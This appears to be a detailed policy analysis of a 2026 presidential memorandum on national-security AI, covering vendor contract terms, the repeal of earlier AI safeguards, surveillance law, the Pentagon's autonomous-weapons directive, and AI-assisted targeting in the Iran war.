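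No agency appears to have published a standard clause under section 2(c) by early December 2026. The closest the Pentagon has come is a 20 October memorandum from John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memorandum gave contracting staff templates for buying large language models, including contract wording. The templates are meant to carry out Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and not favor what he calls ideological dogmas. The article does not mention any term about disabling or changing a model.

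Tenaglia's templates are still relevant to section 3(b). In section 2(d), Trump forbids ideological bias, among other things. If a contract includes a term on such bias, a vendor that violates it has failed to perform, and the agency could terminate the contract for default. The Pentagon also accepts that a company further from the developer may be able to provide less information about a model. A contractor that resells someone else's model could therefore be responsible for behavior it cannot fully explain.

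GSA has gone further for the civilian government, issuing an AI clause around the start of October, before formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry had asked for (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). It deals with some of the same problems as NSPM-11, though it is not an order under the memorandum. A vendor that changes or retires a model must give notice, and the customer gets access to the successor and can run its own tests on it (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Zava, who writes about technology management, recommends the same structure to private companies because a customer cannot tell from notice alone whether the new model works.

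That would suit section 2(c) well, because an official can meaningfully approve a new version only after trying it, ideally while the old one is still running.

GSA's earlier drafts were harsher, and one would have kept vendors from withdrawing a model. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, it would have given the government an irrevocable license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have made contractors responsible for their model suppliers' compliance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that still had serious objections to a revised draft in August, especially to its rules on unbiased AI and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns*). Some of the critics were relieved by the October version but still worried about how it would work in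 practice (Will, *'Hallelujah'*).

No agency appears to have announced a termination or waiver under section 3(b). That is weak evidence that none has occurred, since agencies can end a contract or grant a waiver without announcing it. Emil Michael estimated that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September, but the move began months before NSPM-11, and Vincent attributes it to the breakdown of the negotiations with Anthropic.

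### Objections and replies

The industry's main complaint is that section 3(b) gives officials too much discretion. Seventeen former officials, including Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, made a similar complaint in October about the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic. In a brief that Vincent quotes, they wrote that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" and let this and future administrations punish "any company that falls out of favor". Judge Henderson had warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Section 3(b) adds to this pressure because an agency can end a contract without finding a supply-chain risk.

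The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's policies, defends the government in its statement on Lin's ruling. It argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer adds that a company cannot expect the benefits of becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

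This is a good argument for the vendor-control clause. A commander can't rely on a supplier's assurance of good intentions if the supplier can cut off the model during an operation. The argument is less persuasive for section 3(b), under which officials can punish conduct that gave a company no power over any operation. If a vendor states its limits openly before signing and cannot enforce them afterward, the agency can simply refuse the deal.

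Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that if the administration lost in court, it might attempt a "do-over" by citing NSPM-11 and trying again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman thought this was unlikely to succeed legally and saw the memorandum as preparation for future disputes with any vendor. She seems to have been right so far, partly because the government won its more important case. Horowitz asks how the United States gains from depriving itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Michael answers such concerns by saying that the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, whoever made it, because the leading company changes every month.

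## Due in September: new rules for how agencies may use AI

The terms for vendors applied from the day Trump signed NSPM-11, but the new rules for agencies' own use of AI still had to be written. He removed the old rules on 5 June and gave officials until 3 September to write replacements. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published any.

The main loss was the Biden framework, with its nine bans and its safeguards for high-impact uses. When Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", some less noticed requirements lapsed too:

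- Agencies that used AI in decisions about their own staff had to tell employees when it had contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, they also had to offer an appeal to a human.
- Department heads could ban further uses or add to the high-impact list, and had to publish their unclassified additions.
- The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and several other departments had to account to the president every year, for at least five years, for what they had done under NSM-25.
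- The Justice Department had to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies acquire and use AI.

Trump could not rescind laws passed by Congress. A 2007 law, for instance, still requires the Pentagon, the main intelligence agencies and several other departments to have privacy and civil liberties officers, who issue regular, partly public reports. The framework also required these officers to list every AI waiver in their reports, but that requirement no longer applies.

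### The replacement policy and the committee that must write it

In section 3(c), Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a joint policy on how agencies may use AI in those systems. He said little about what it should contain. It must be "appropriate", follow section 2 and include "implementation and reporting requirements", but he did not say who should receive the reports.

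In NSM-25, Biden required the framework "and any successor document" to contain ten things, including bans, a yearly inventory and protection for whistleblowers. He also required the framework to be public. Without those requirements, a policy could satisfy Trump's order even if it were secret or had no bans beyond the few in section 2(d).

The closest thing to a minimum is Trump's instruction to "maximize consistency" with the civilian rules in OMB's memorandum M-25-21. Those rules keep safeguards for high-impact uses, so the committee would restore much of what lapsed in June if it followed them closely. But it has to follow them only "to the extent appropriate", and it could easily argue that spying and combat are too different from civilian work such as processing benefit claims.

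A week after signing NSPM-11, Trump reorganized the committee in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It now has four members: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government as a whole, and a deputy to the director of the National Security Agency. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Agencies that run national security systems must obey the committee's directives, so an AI policy issued as a directive would bind them.

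All four committee members are technology or security officials, and NSPM-12 is entirely about cybersecurity. The Attorney General may recommend an adviser, but no privacy or civil liberties official is a member. The committee seems better suited to deciding how to isolate a model on a secret network than to deciding whether an agency should use one to guess people's emotions.

Trump also ordered a classified annex, due the same day. The order is one sentence long and describes the annex's subject only as "sensitive national security issues". NSM-25 also had a classified annex. Such an annex can permit things as well as restrict them, so even after the public policy appears, outsiders will not know whether it has secret exceptions.

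Finally, agencies are to bring their own policies into line with the new guidance and review them every year. Trump tied this step to the guidance rather than a date, so a delay in the committee's policy will delay the steps that follow.

### After 3 September

No policy has been published, but the committee may have met its deadline by posting the policy on an online portal. NSPM-12 provides for such a portal, where the people who run national security systems can read the committee's guidance. Still, it seems more likely that the policy is late. Contractors run many of these systems and would have to follow the policy, and they and their lawyers would probably not all have kept quiet about it for three months.

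Trump also gave the committee 30 days to revise its procedures, 60 days to set its priorities for the next year, and 90 days to review every policy it had ever issued and decide which to drop. That review was due about a week after the AI policy.

The annex is harder to judge, because officials can finish a classified document on time without telling anyone outside the government.

Every federal use of AI had fallen under either the framework or OMB's civilian memorandum. After 5 June, the only government-wide AI policy written specifically for national security systems was NSPM-11, whose section 2 consists of general principles. In the meantime, the Constitution and the statutes on surveillance and privacy have still applied, as have agencies' own policies, at least where they did not depend on NSM-25. The Pentagon has also had Hegseth's January strategy.

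Some narrower guidance also existed. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees how agencies handle classified information, had issued a notice in March on using such information with AI tools. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026) observes that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed procedures on 31 August for developing software with AI, which took effect on 8 September. The Pentagon was evidently able to finish its own AI rules that summer, and Davies' office also holds the Pentagon's seat on the committee.

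None of this replaces the nine bans. On 4 June, a rule covering every agency required an interrogator to have a "lawful and justified reason" to use software to judge whether a detainee was afraid. By 6 June that rule was gone, and whether an interrogator could use such software depended on general law and any rules the interrogator's own agency had written.

### What section 2(d) forbids

Section 2(d), which has applied since June, forbids the national security enterprise from developing or using American AI to censor speech, to build in ideological bias, or to carry out surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". All use of AI must also comply with the Constitution and with laws that protect Americans' privacy. Commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for this "at every level of command", and that accountability must keep pace with what AI can do.

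Section 6 does not define censorship, ideological bias or surveillance, so officials have to decide what these words mean. Censorship is probably the easiest to define, since the First Amendment already limits what the government may suppress.

Ideological bias is a more difficult issue. The White House fact sheet accuses Biden of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" but does not identify them. The most likely candidates are the framework's instructions to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance and to look for harmful bias. The bias instruction required agencies to check, where applicable, whether a model performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. This is ordinary quality control for a system such as face recognition, and Trump's own demand for reliable AI seems to require it. But officials might hesitate to order the check in case it is considered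 an ideological mandate.

Under section 2(d), commanders answer to their superiors and ultimately to the president. This accountability constrains subordinates who break the rules, but only weakly constrains orders from the top.

### Commercially bought data and the word "unlawful"

The ban on surveillance depends on what the law already forbids, and the law is unsettled where AI makes the most difference. Many phone apps record where their users go, and companies called data brokers sell those records, which intelligence agencies can also buy.

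In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week of location records from a phone company. The government had used a court order in that case, and the justices did not rule on purchased data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the decision required a warrant for data it could buy. Privacy lawyers reply that the Court was worried about how much a long record of someone's movements reveals, and that the record reveals just as much when the government buys it. Both are reasonable readings of the case.

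When people had to do the analysis, the time it took limited the harm, since an analyst might follow only a few phones. An AI system can go through the records of a whole city, work out where each phone's owner sleeps, works and prays, and identify everyone who was at a particular protest. Amodei was thinking of this kind of surveillance when he told the Pentagon that existing law did not address what AI makes possible.

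If the agency's lawyers conclude that the purchase was lawful, section 2(d) does not stop the analysis. They might not even regard the analysis as surveillance, since the agency already owns the records. The word "unauthorized" adds a little protection, because it covers an officer who searches the data without the approvals that agency rules require. But the people who can give those approvals also work for the president. The fact sheet omits "unauthorized" and promises only that there will be no "unlawful" surveillance.

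The Biden framework would not have stopped the purchase either. It would have banned the list of protesters if the agency was tracking them solely for exercising their rights. Its ban on inferring someone's religion applied only to biometric data, so an agency could have inferred it from visits to a mosque. But the agency would have needed a written assessment and human oversight if the results helped label someone a security threat. Unlike section 2(d), then, the framework put some limits on surveillance that was both lawful and approved.

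Vinh Nguyen asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what is lawful. NSPM-11 leaves the question open, which in practice favors the executive branch, because its lawyers answer first and usually in secret. Courts may never rule on it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign intelligence program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them. Congress could settle the question for purchased data by passing a law.

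### The old and new rules compared

The right-hand column covers only what Trump put in NSPM-11 itself. The committee's policy could add to every row.

| | Biden framework, to 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11, from 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine bans for all agencies; departments could add more | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Risk assessment | Written assessment before each high-impact use; no use unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks | No assessment of individual uses; "rigorous" testing of systems for security and function |
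| Human oversight | Trained operators, clear human responsibility for decisions, and senior approval for the riskiest uses | Commanders and agency heads accountable; systems must be controllable |
| Public reporting | Yearly oversight reports and waiver totals, as far as secrecy allowed | None |
| Waivers | Up to a year and renewable, for safeguards but not for bans | None for uses of AI; section 3(b) waivers concern vendors |
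| Who checks compliance | Chief AI officer, governance board, and privacy and civil liberties officers; the national security adviser received inventories | Commanders and agency heads; no new oversight body |

The new column lists no waivers because no required safeguards are left to waive, not because the rule is stricter.

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a language model on a classified network to score applications for analyst jobs. Under the framework, according to the AGORA archive's copy of the White House document, AI is presumed to affect federal personnel if it significantly influences hiring decisions. Before using the model, the agency would have had to write down why it was better than the alternatives, test it on realistic applications, check whether it scored some groups unfairly, and, where appropriate, consult its workforce. The agency should then have told rejected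 applicants that AI contributed to the decision and, where practicable, given them a way to ask a person to review it.

The agency's lawyers could have argued that early screening fell outside the framework's general definition, which covered employees, service members and people who already had a job offer. But the presumption about hiring decisions would have made that argument hard to win.

Under NSPM-11 alone, the agency must make sure the model works reliably and does not embed ideological bias, and its director is accountable if something goes wrong. The agency does not have to weigh benefits against risks or tell applicants about the model. Federal law still forbids discrimination in hiring, but applicants who never learn that a model scored them will find it hard to show that it discriminated.

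The committee's policy might not change this much. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised civilian agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The committee could adopt the same view if it aims for consistency with civilian practice. That consistency would restore some of the lost safeguards, but it could leave job applicants with less protection than the Biden framework gave them.

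### Removed guardrails or continuity

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that Trump removed the practical part of the old rules but kept the statements of principle. In 2024, EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* identified the framework as the place where the government explained how it would protect people's rights. In June 2026, EPIC complained that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect civil liberties but gives them little guidance on how to do so, and that most of the memorandum works against that goal.

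The text supports the narrower complaint well. Section 3(f) ended the framework without preserving any of its bans, and section 3(c) does not require the committee to bring them back. The broader claim is weaker, because much of NSPM-11 is about computing centers, training, and protecting models from theft, which need not threaten anyone's privacy. EPIC's best evidence for the broader claim is probably the adoption pillar, where Trump wants "unnecessary barriers" removed without explaining how to tell them from safeguards.

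EPIC also objects to section 2(d)'s reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. EPIC is right that the phrase is too narrow, since the main surveillance laws protect "United States persons", a term that includes permanent residents. The legal effect is probably small, because Trump cannot narrow a statute by memorandum. The greater danger is that the committee will copy the phrase into its policy and staff will then treat permanent residents' data as unprotected.

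Michael Horowitz sees continuity between Biden's and Trump's directives because both keep humans responsible for military AI. He considers this the right approach, and one that experts from both parties have supported for years. The directives also have much the same structure. Both tell officials to keep the national security rules as close as possible to OMB's civilian ones, require departments to review their guidance every year, and put sensitive matters in a classified annex.

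Biden published his detailed rules on the same day as his memorandum, while Trump repealed them before he had his own. If the committee issues something close to M-25-21, Horowitz will look largely right about the rules on use. Until then, EPIC better describes what binds an agency.

Horowitz himself questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and says that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. These doubts weaken his case for continuity more than he seems to acknowledge. Under Biden's rules, an outsider who distrusted the president could at least look for a yearly report, a count of waivers or a department's list of banned uses. NSPM-11 requires none of these.

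## Due in September: the new directive on autonomous weapons

Biden's list of banned uses lapsed in June, but the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons remained in force because it is in a separate document, Directive 3000.09. In section 3(a) of NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026. As far as the public can tell, weapons programs still have to follow the January 2023 version.

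Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), left the core of the policy unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change".

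### Classes of weapon

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who chooses each target, though many people believe it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit anyone from developing or using such weapons. The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop is harder to dispel because the Pentagon encourages it. In June a defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but the directive does not require it.

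The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how advanced the technology is.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks one target or a specific group; the weapon may track it and home in | A missile that follows a tank an operator has chosen |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
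| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | A drone that searches for enemy radars and dives on them |

Weapons in the last class have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radars by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber weapons. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's air-defense network therefore needs no approval under the directive. The exclusion of cyber weapons probably matters more now than in 2023, because frontier models have become much better at hacking.

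### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known rule is that every weapon it covers must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level of judgment applies to every situation. The judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and is not required for each shot.

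Suppose a commander knows that an enemy tank battalion is crossing an empty valley. She sends a drone to attack any tank it finds there in the next half hour. Nobody chooses a particular tank, but she has decided on the place, the time and the kind of target, and those decisions could well be enough. They probably would not be enough if she sent the same drone over a town for a day.

There is a good case for flexibility, since a gun that protects a ship from missiles has to fire before anyone could approve each shot. But flexibility also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate, and outsiders have no standard for proving them wrong.

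The more specific duties probably do more to restrain a weapons program, because testers can check whether it has met them. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or prompt an operator for further instructions. Operators need clear controls to switch its functions on and off. The military must test it in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. If the software changes later, testers have to confirm that the critical safety features still work.

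These duties allow for some accidents. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest level possible.

Weapons that use AI must also comply with the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which require, among other things, that operators be able to shut down a system that misbehaves. In October a congressional watchdog reported that some AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

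### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need personal approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its refusal to allow Claude in such weapons, holds the research and engineering post.

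Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones, again by targeting equipment;
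- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second exemption covers most missile defense, which is the strongest example of why a commander might need a machine to choose targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

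### One drone through the process

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone that circles over a ten-by-ten-kilometer area, recognizes enemy tanks and dives on one, even if jamming has cut its radio link.

1. The Army first works out which class the drone belongs to. An operator can assign a semi-autonomous weapon to "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but "any tank in this area" is a general class of target. The drone is therefore autonomous. It attacks instead of defending, and nobody supervises it, so no exemption applies.
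2. Before formal development, the Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The three officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps the drone within its limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check the protections against tampering, the plans for testing and for following the AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.
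3. The Army builds the drone and tests it against jamming, decoys and an opponent who changes tactics.
4. Before fielding, the reviewers want evidence in place of plans. The tests must show how the drone performs and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Operators must have adequate training, and the lawyers must have finished their review.
5. If the Army later teaches the drone to attack trucks, or wants to use it in cities, the change may go substantially beyond what the officials approved. In that case it needs both reviews again.

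The Army could avoid the senior review by requiring an operator to confirm each tank on a screen, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones seem to work this way. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

The exemption depends on what the military intends, so a drone can qualify even if its software is able to skip the confirmation. The directive forbids commanders to use it that way without approval, but a rule is easier to break in an emergency than a physical limit. (Trump took the opposite approach to vendors in section 2(c) of NSPM-11, where only capability counts.)

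It is unclear whether any weapon has completed this process. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that the directive had not yet required a senior review of any weapon, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the ones that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress has since required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so members of the defense committees should know more.

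Human Rights Watch criticized the 2023 version of the directive for doing nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban. The US government opposes one, and argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That could be true of a well-tested weapon used in a setting its designers foresaw.

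### The order in section 3(a)

Section 3(a) requires Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year because AI is changing quickly. The update must be consistent with section 2 and make sure the military adopts AI deliberately, in forms that respect the chain of command and commanders' authority over operations. Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to loosen or tighten the rules, and mentioned neither human judgment nor the senior review.

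Section 2 could support either looser or stricter rules. Its adoption pillar calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a hurried program manager could easily count the senior review as one. But the assurance pillar requires AI to be controllable. Taken strictly, this is tougher than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link, and militaries build autonomous drones mainly to have weapons that work without one. Officials would probably reply that limits set before launch provide enough control.

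The clearest change is that the directive will be reviewed every year. The original went ten years before its first substantial revision, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* welcomes the fixed schedule. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later. But a weapon can take years to develop, so the rules may change between its first and second reviews.

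### Questions and proposals for the update

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth a letter with six questions. Gallego (2026) asked

- how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when AI only recommends the targets;
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to weaken American access to allied territory;
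- how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into killing the wrong people;
- what protected civilians in countries that host US forces;
- whether and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory;
- who was responsible for limiting civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon drone organization, had staff for it.

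The second and third questions contain his most original argument. An enemy that tricked an American drone into killing villagers near a US base might get the host government to close the base. Even commanders impatient with ethical objections would have reason to worry about that.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not yet heard back. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

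Horowitz was less concerned, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. This is a good reason to expect the Pentagon to keep its tests for malfunctions and friendly fire. It is less reassuring about foreign civilians, since a weapon can reliably hit what its operators wrongly believe to be a military target.

Just Security argues that the directive's definitions should be updated rather than replaced. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation was clearly a "specific target group" when the commander chose it, but the directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the software decides which tanks belonged to the group, and the commander's responsibility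 for a mistake becomes uncertain. Hegseth could fix much of this with a short addition, for example that a formation stops counting as a target group after a set time or once it breaks up.

Just Security also says the directive should address AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action. CSIS goes further and proposes rewriting the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs other weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the important decisions are moving from individual drones to the software that coordinates many of them.

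The change would be useful where software commands armed drones directly, although the existing definition could arguably cover the software and drones together as one weapon system. The change would not cover software that recommends a target for a person to approve, because the person still intervenes.

CSIS also warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. The evidence for this warning could be clearer, since CSIS says in the same paper that no country has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, though Russia's V2U has come closest.

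### After 3 September

The Pentagon seems more likely to have delayed the update than to have finished it and kept it secret. Trump did not require publication, but the department published the 2012 and 2023 versions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law also requires the Secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If Hegseth had signed an update on 3 September, the committees should have known by 3 October, and some of their members would have had good reason to talk about it.

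The executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise Pentagon directives without approval from Congress, as one expert told Small Wars Journal. He said it can revise them "quietly", but the rules on notifying Congress make it hard to lawfully hide a change or waiver of this directive from lawmakers, even if the public never hears of it.

While the update was pending, the Pentagon approved a new version of its "Joint Targeting" doctrine, which guides how the armed forces choose and strike targets. It did so in April, before Trump signed NSPM-11, and has not published the doctrine. Bloomberg saw internal documents in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report in French. A person starts each step under the existing procedures, but the new doctrine envisages AI starting some steps while a person supervises.

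A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the new doctrine. Software might detect a vehicle, request a second image and draft a plan of attack before anyone reviews the case. A person would still make the decision, but would get involved late in the process and mostly see evidence that the software had gathered.

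### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also reorganized the people who buy and use autonomous weapons. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that around the start of July he ordered a single manager for the military's unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced a much larger change, a US Autonomous Warfare Command that would speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the Army or Navy does for itself. Hegseth wants the command in place by 1 October 2027, but he needs legislation from Congress to create it fully.

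A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the team. They set deadlines in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team had until 4 December to send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on career fields for robotics. It must discuss the new authorities with Congress by 31 December, and the Pentagon must send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

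The Pentagon's spending plans suggest that it is serious about autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

The new command gives the Pentagon a practical reason to finish the update. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities responsible for designing autonomous weapons, testing them and submitting them for review. If the new command developed its own weapons, that list would not cover it. Those weapons would still need the senior review, but the directive should specify who must request it and who pays for the tests.

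### Maven and the speed of the Iran war

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 exposed a bigger gap in the directive. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The average does not measure the time spent on each strike, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen some targets before the war. In a sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited AI with helping the military strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

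The main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources on a digital map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. By March 2026 every regional command used it, and the Pentagon had decided to give it stable long-term funding (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)). According to Stanley in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a commander can use it to identify a target on the screen, choose among weapons and plans of attack, and send the order. It replaces eight or nine other programs.

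Maven recommends targets, a person selects them, and a separate aircraft or missile carries out the strike. Maven is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and probably not a weapon at all, so the directive does not apply to it. The directive requires the Pentagon to test a missile's guidance system, but not the software that recommended the target. Biden's ban on untested AI estimates of civilian casualties partly filled this gap, but it lapsed on 5 June.

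The law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI, legal experts told CNN. A House proposal would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

Former commanders defend the use of AI for analysis. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because there were too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports finding and striking targets from AI that controls the process. The Pentagon is now speeding up its work on AI that supports targeting. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on one such project in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options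 ‘within seconds’*.

### The Minab school strike

Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to NOTUS, the military had labeled the building a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes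 a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented the strike on any of these accounts. If a person approved the target based on an old record, the attack involved human judgment, but that judgment was wrong. A requirement to check a recent image of each building might have helped more than any rule about autonomy.

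### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to give people real control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses' concerns went beyond autonomous weapons. As AI takes over more of the work of finding and recommending targets, people have less time to step in.

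The criticism is persuasive when an officer has a minute to approve a target and cannot see where the information came from. That officer can catch an obvious mistake but not a school that the database lists as a barracks. The criticism is weaker if the software gives the officer more time than before and shows the age and source of each record. AI could also reduce mistakes by searching for signs that a building is a school.

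Commanders can use the time that AI saves to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. In describing the Iran campaign, the Pentagon emphasizes the number of targets. Hegseth could use the overdue update to require a minimum check before each strike, but section 3(a) does not oblige him to.

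## By October: faster buying, more computing power and more staff

Trump complains in section 4(a) that the public can use more capable AI than national security staff can. This was true of secret work. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model to the public in May 2024, but agencies could not use it for top-secret work until January 2025, eight months later, when Microsoft won approval to offer it in its top-secret cloud (DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*). GPT-4, released in March 2023, took longer. It was in the same cloud by May 2024, but only for testing.

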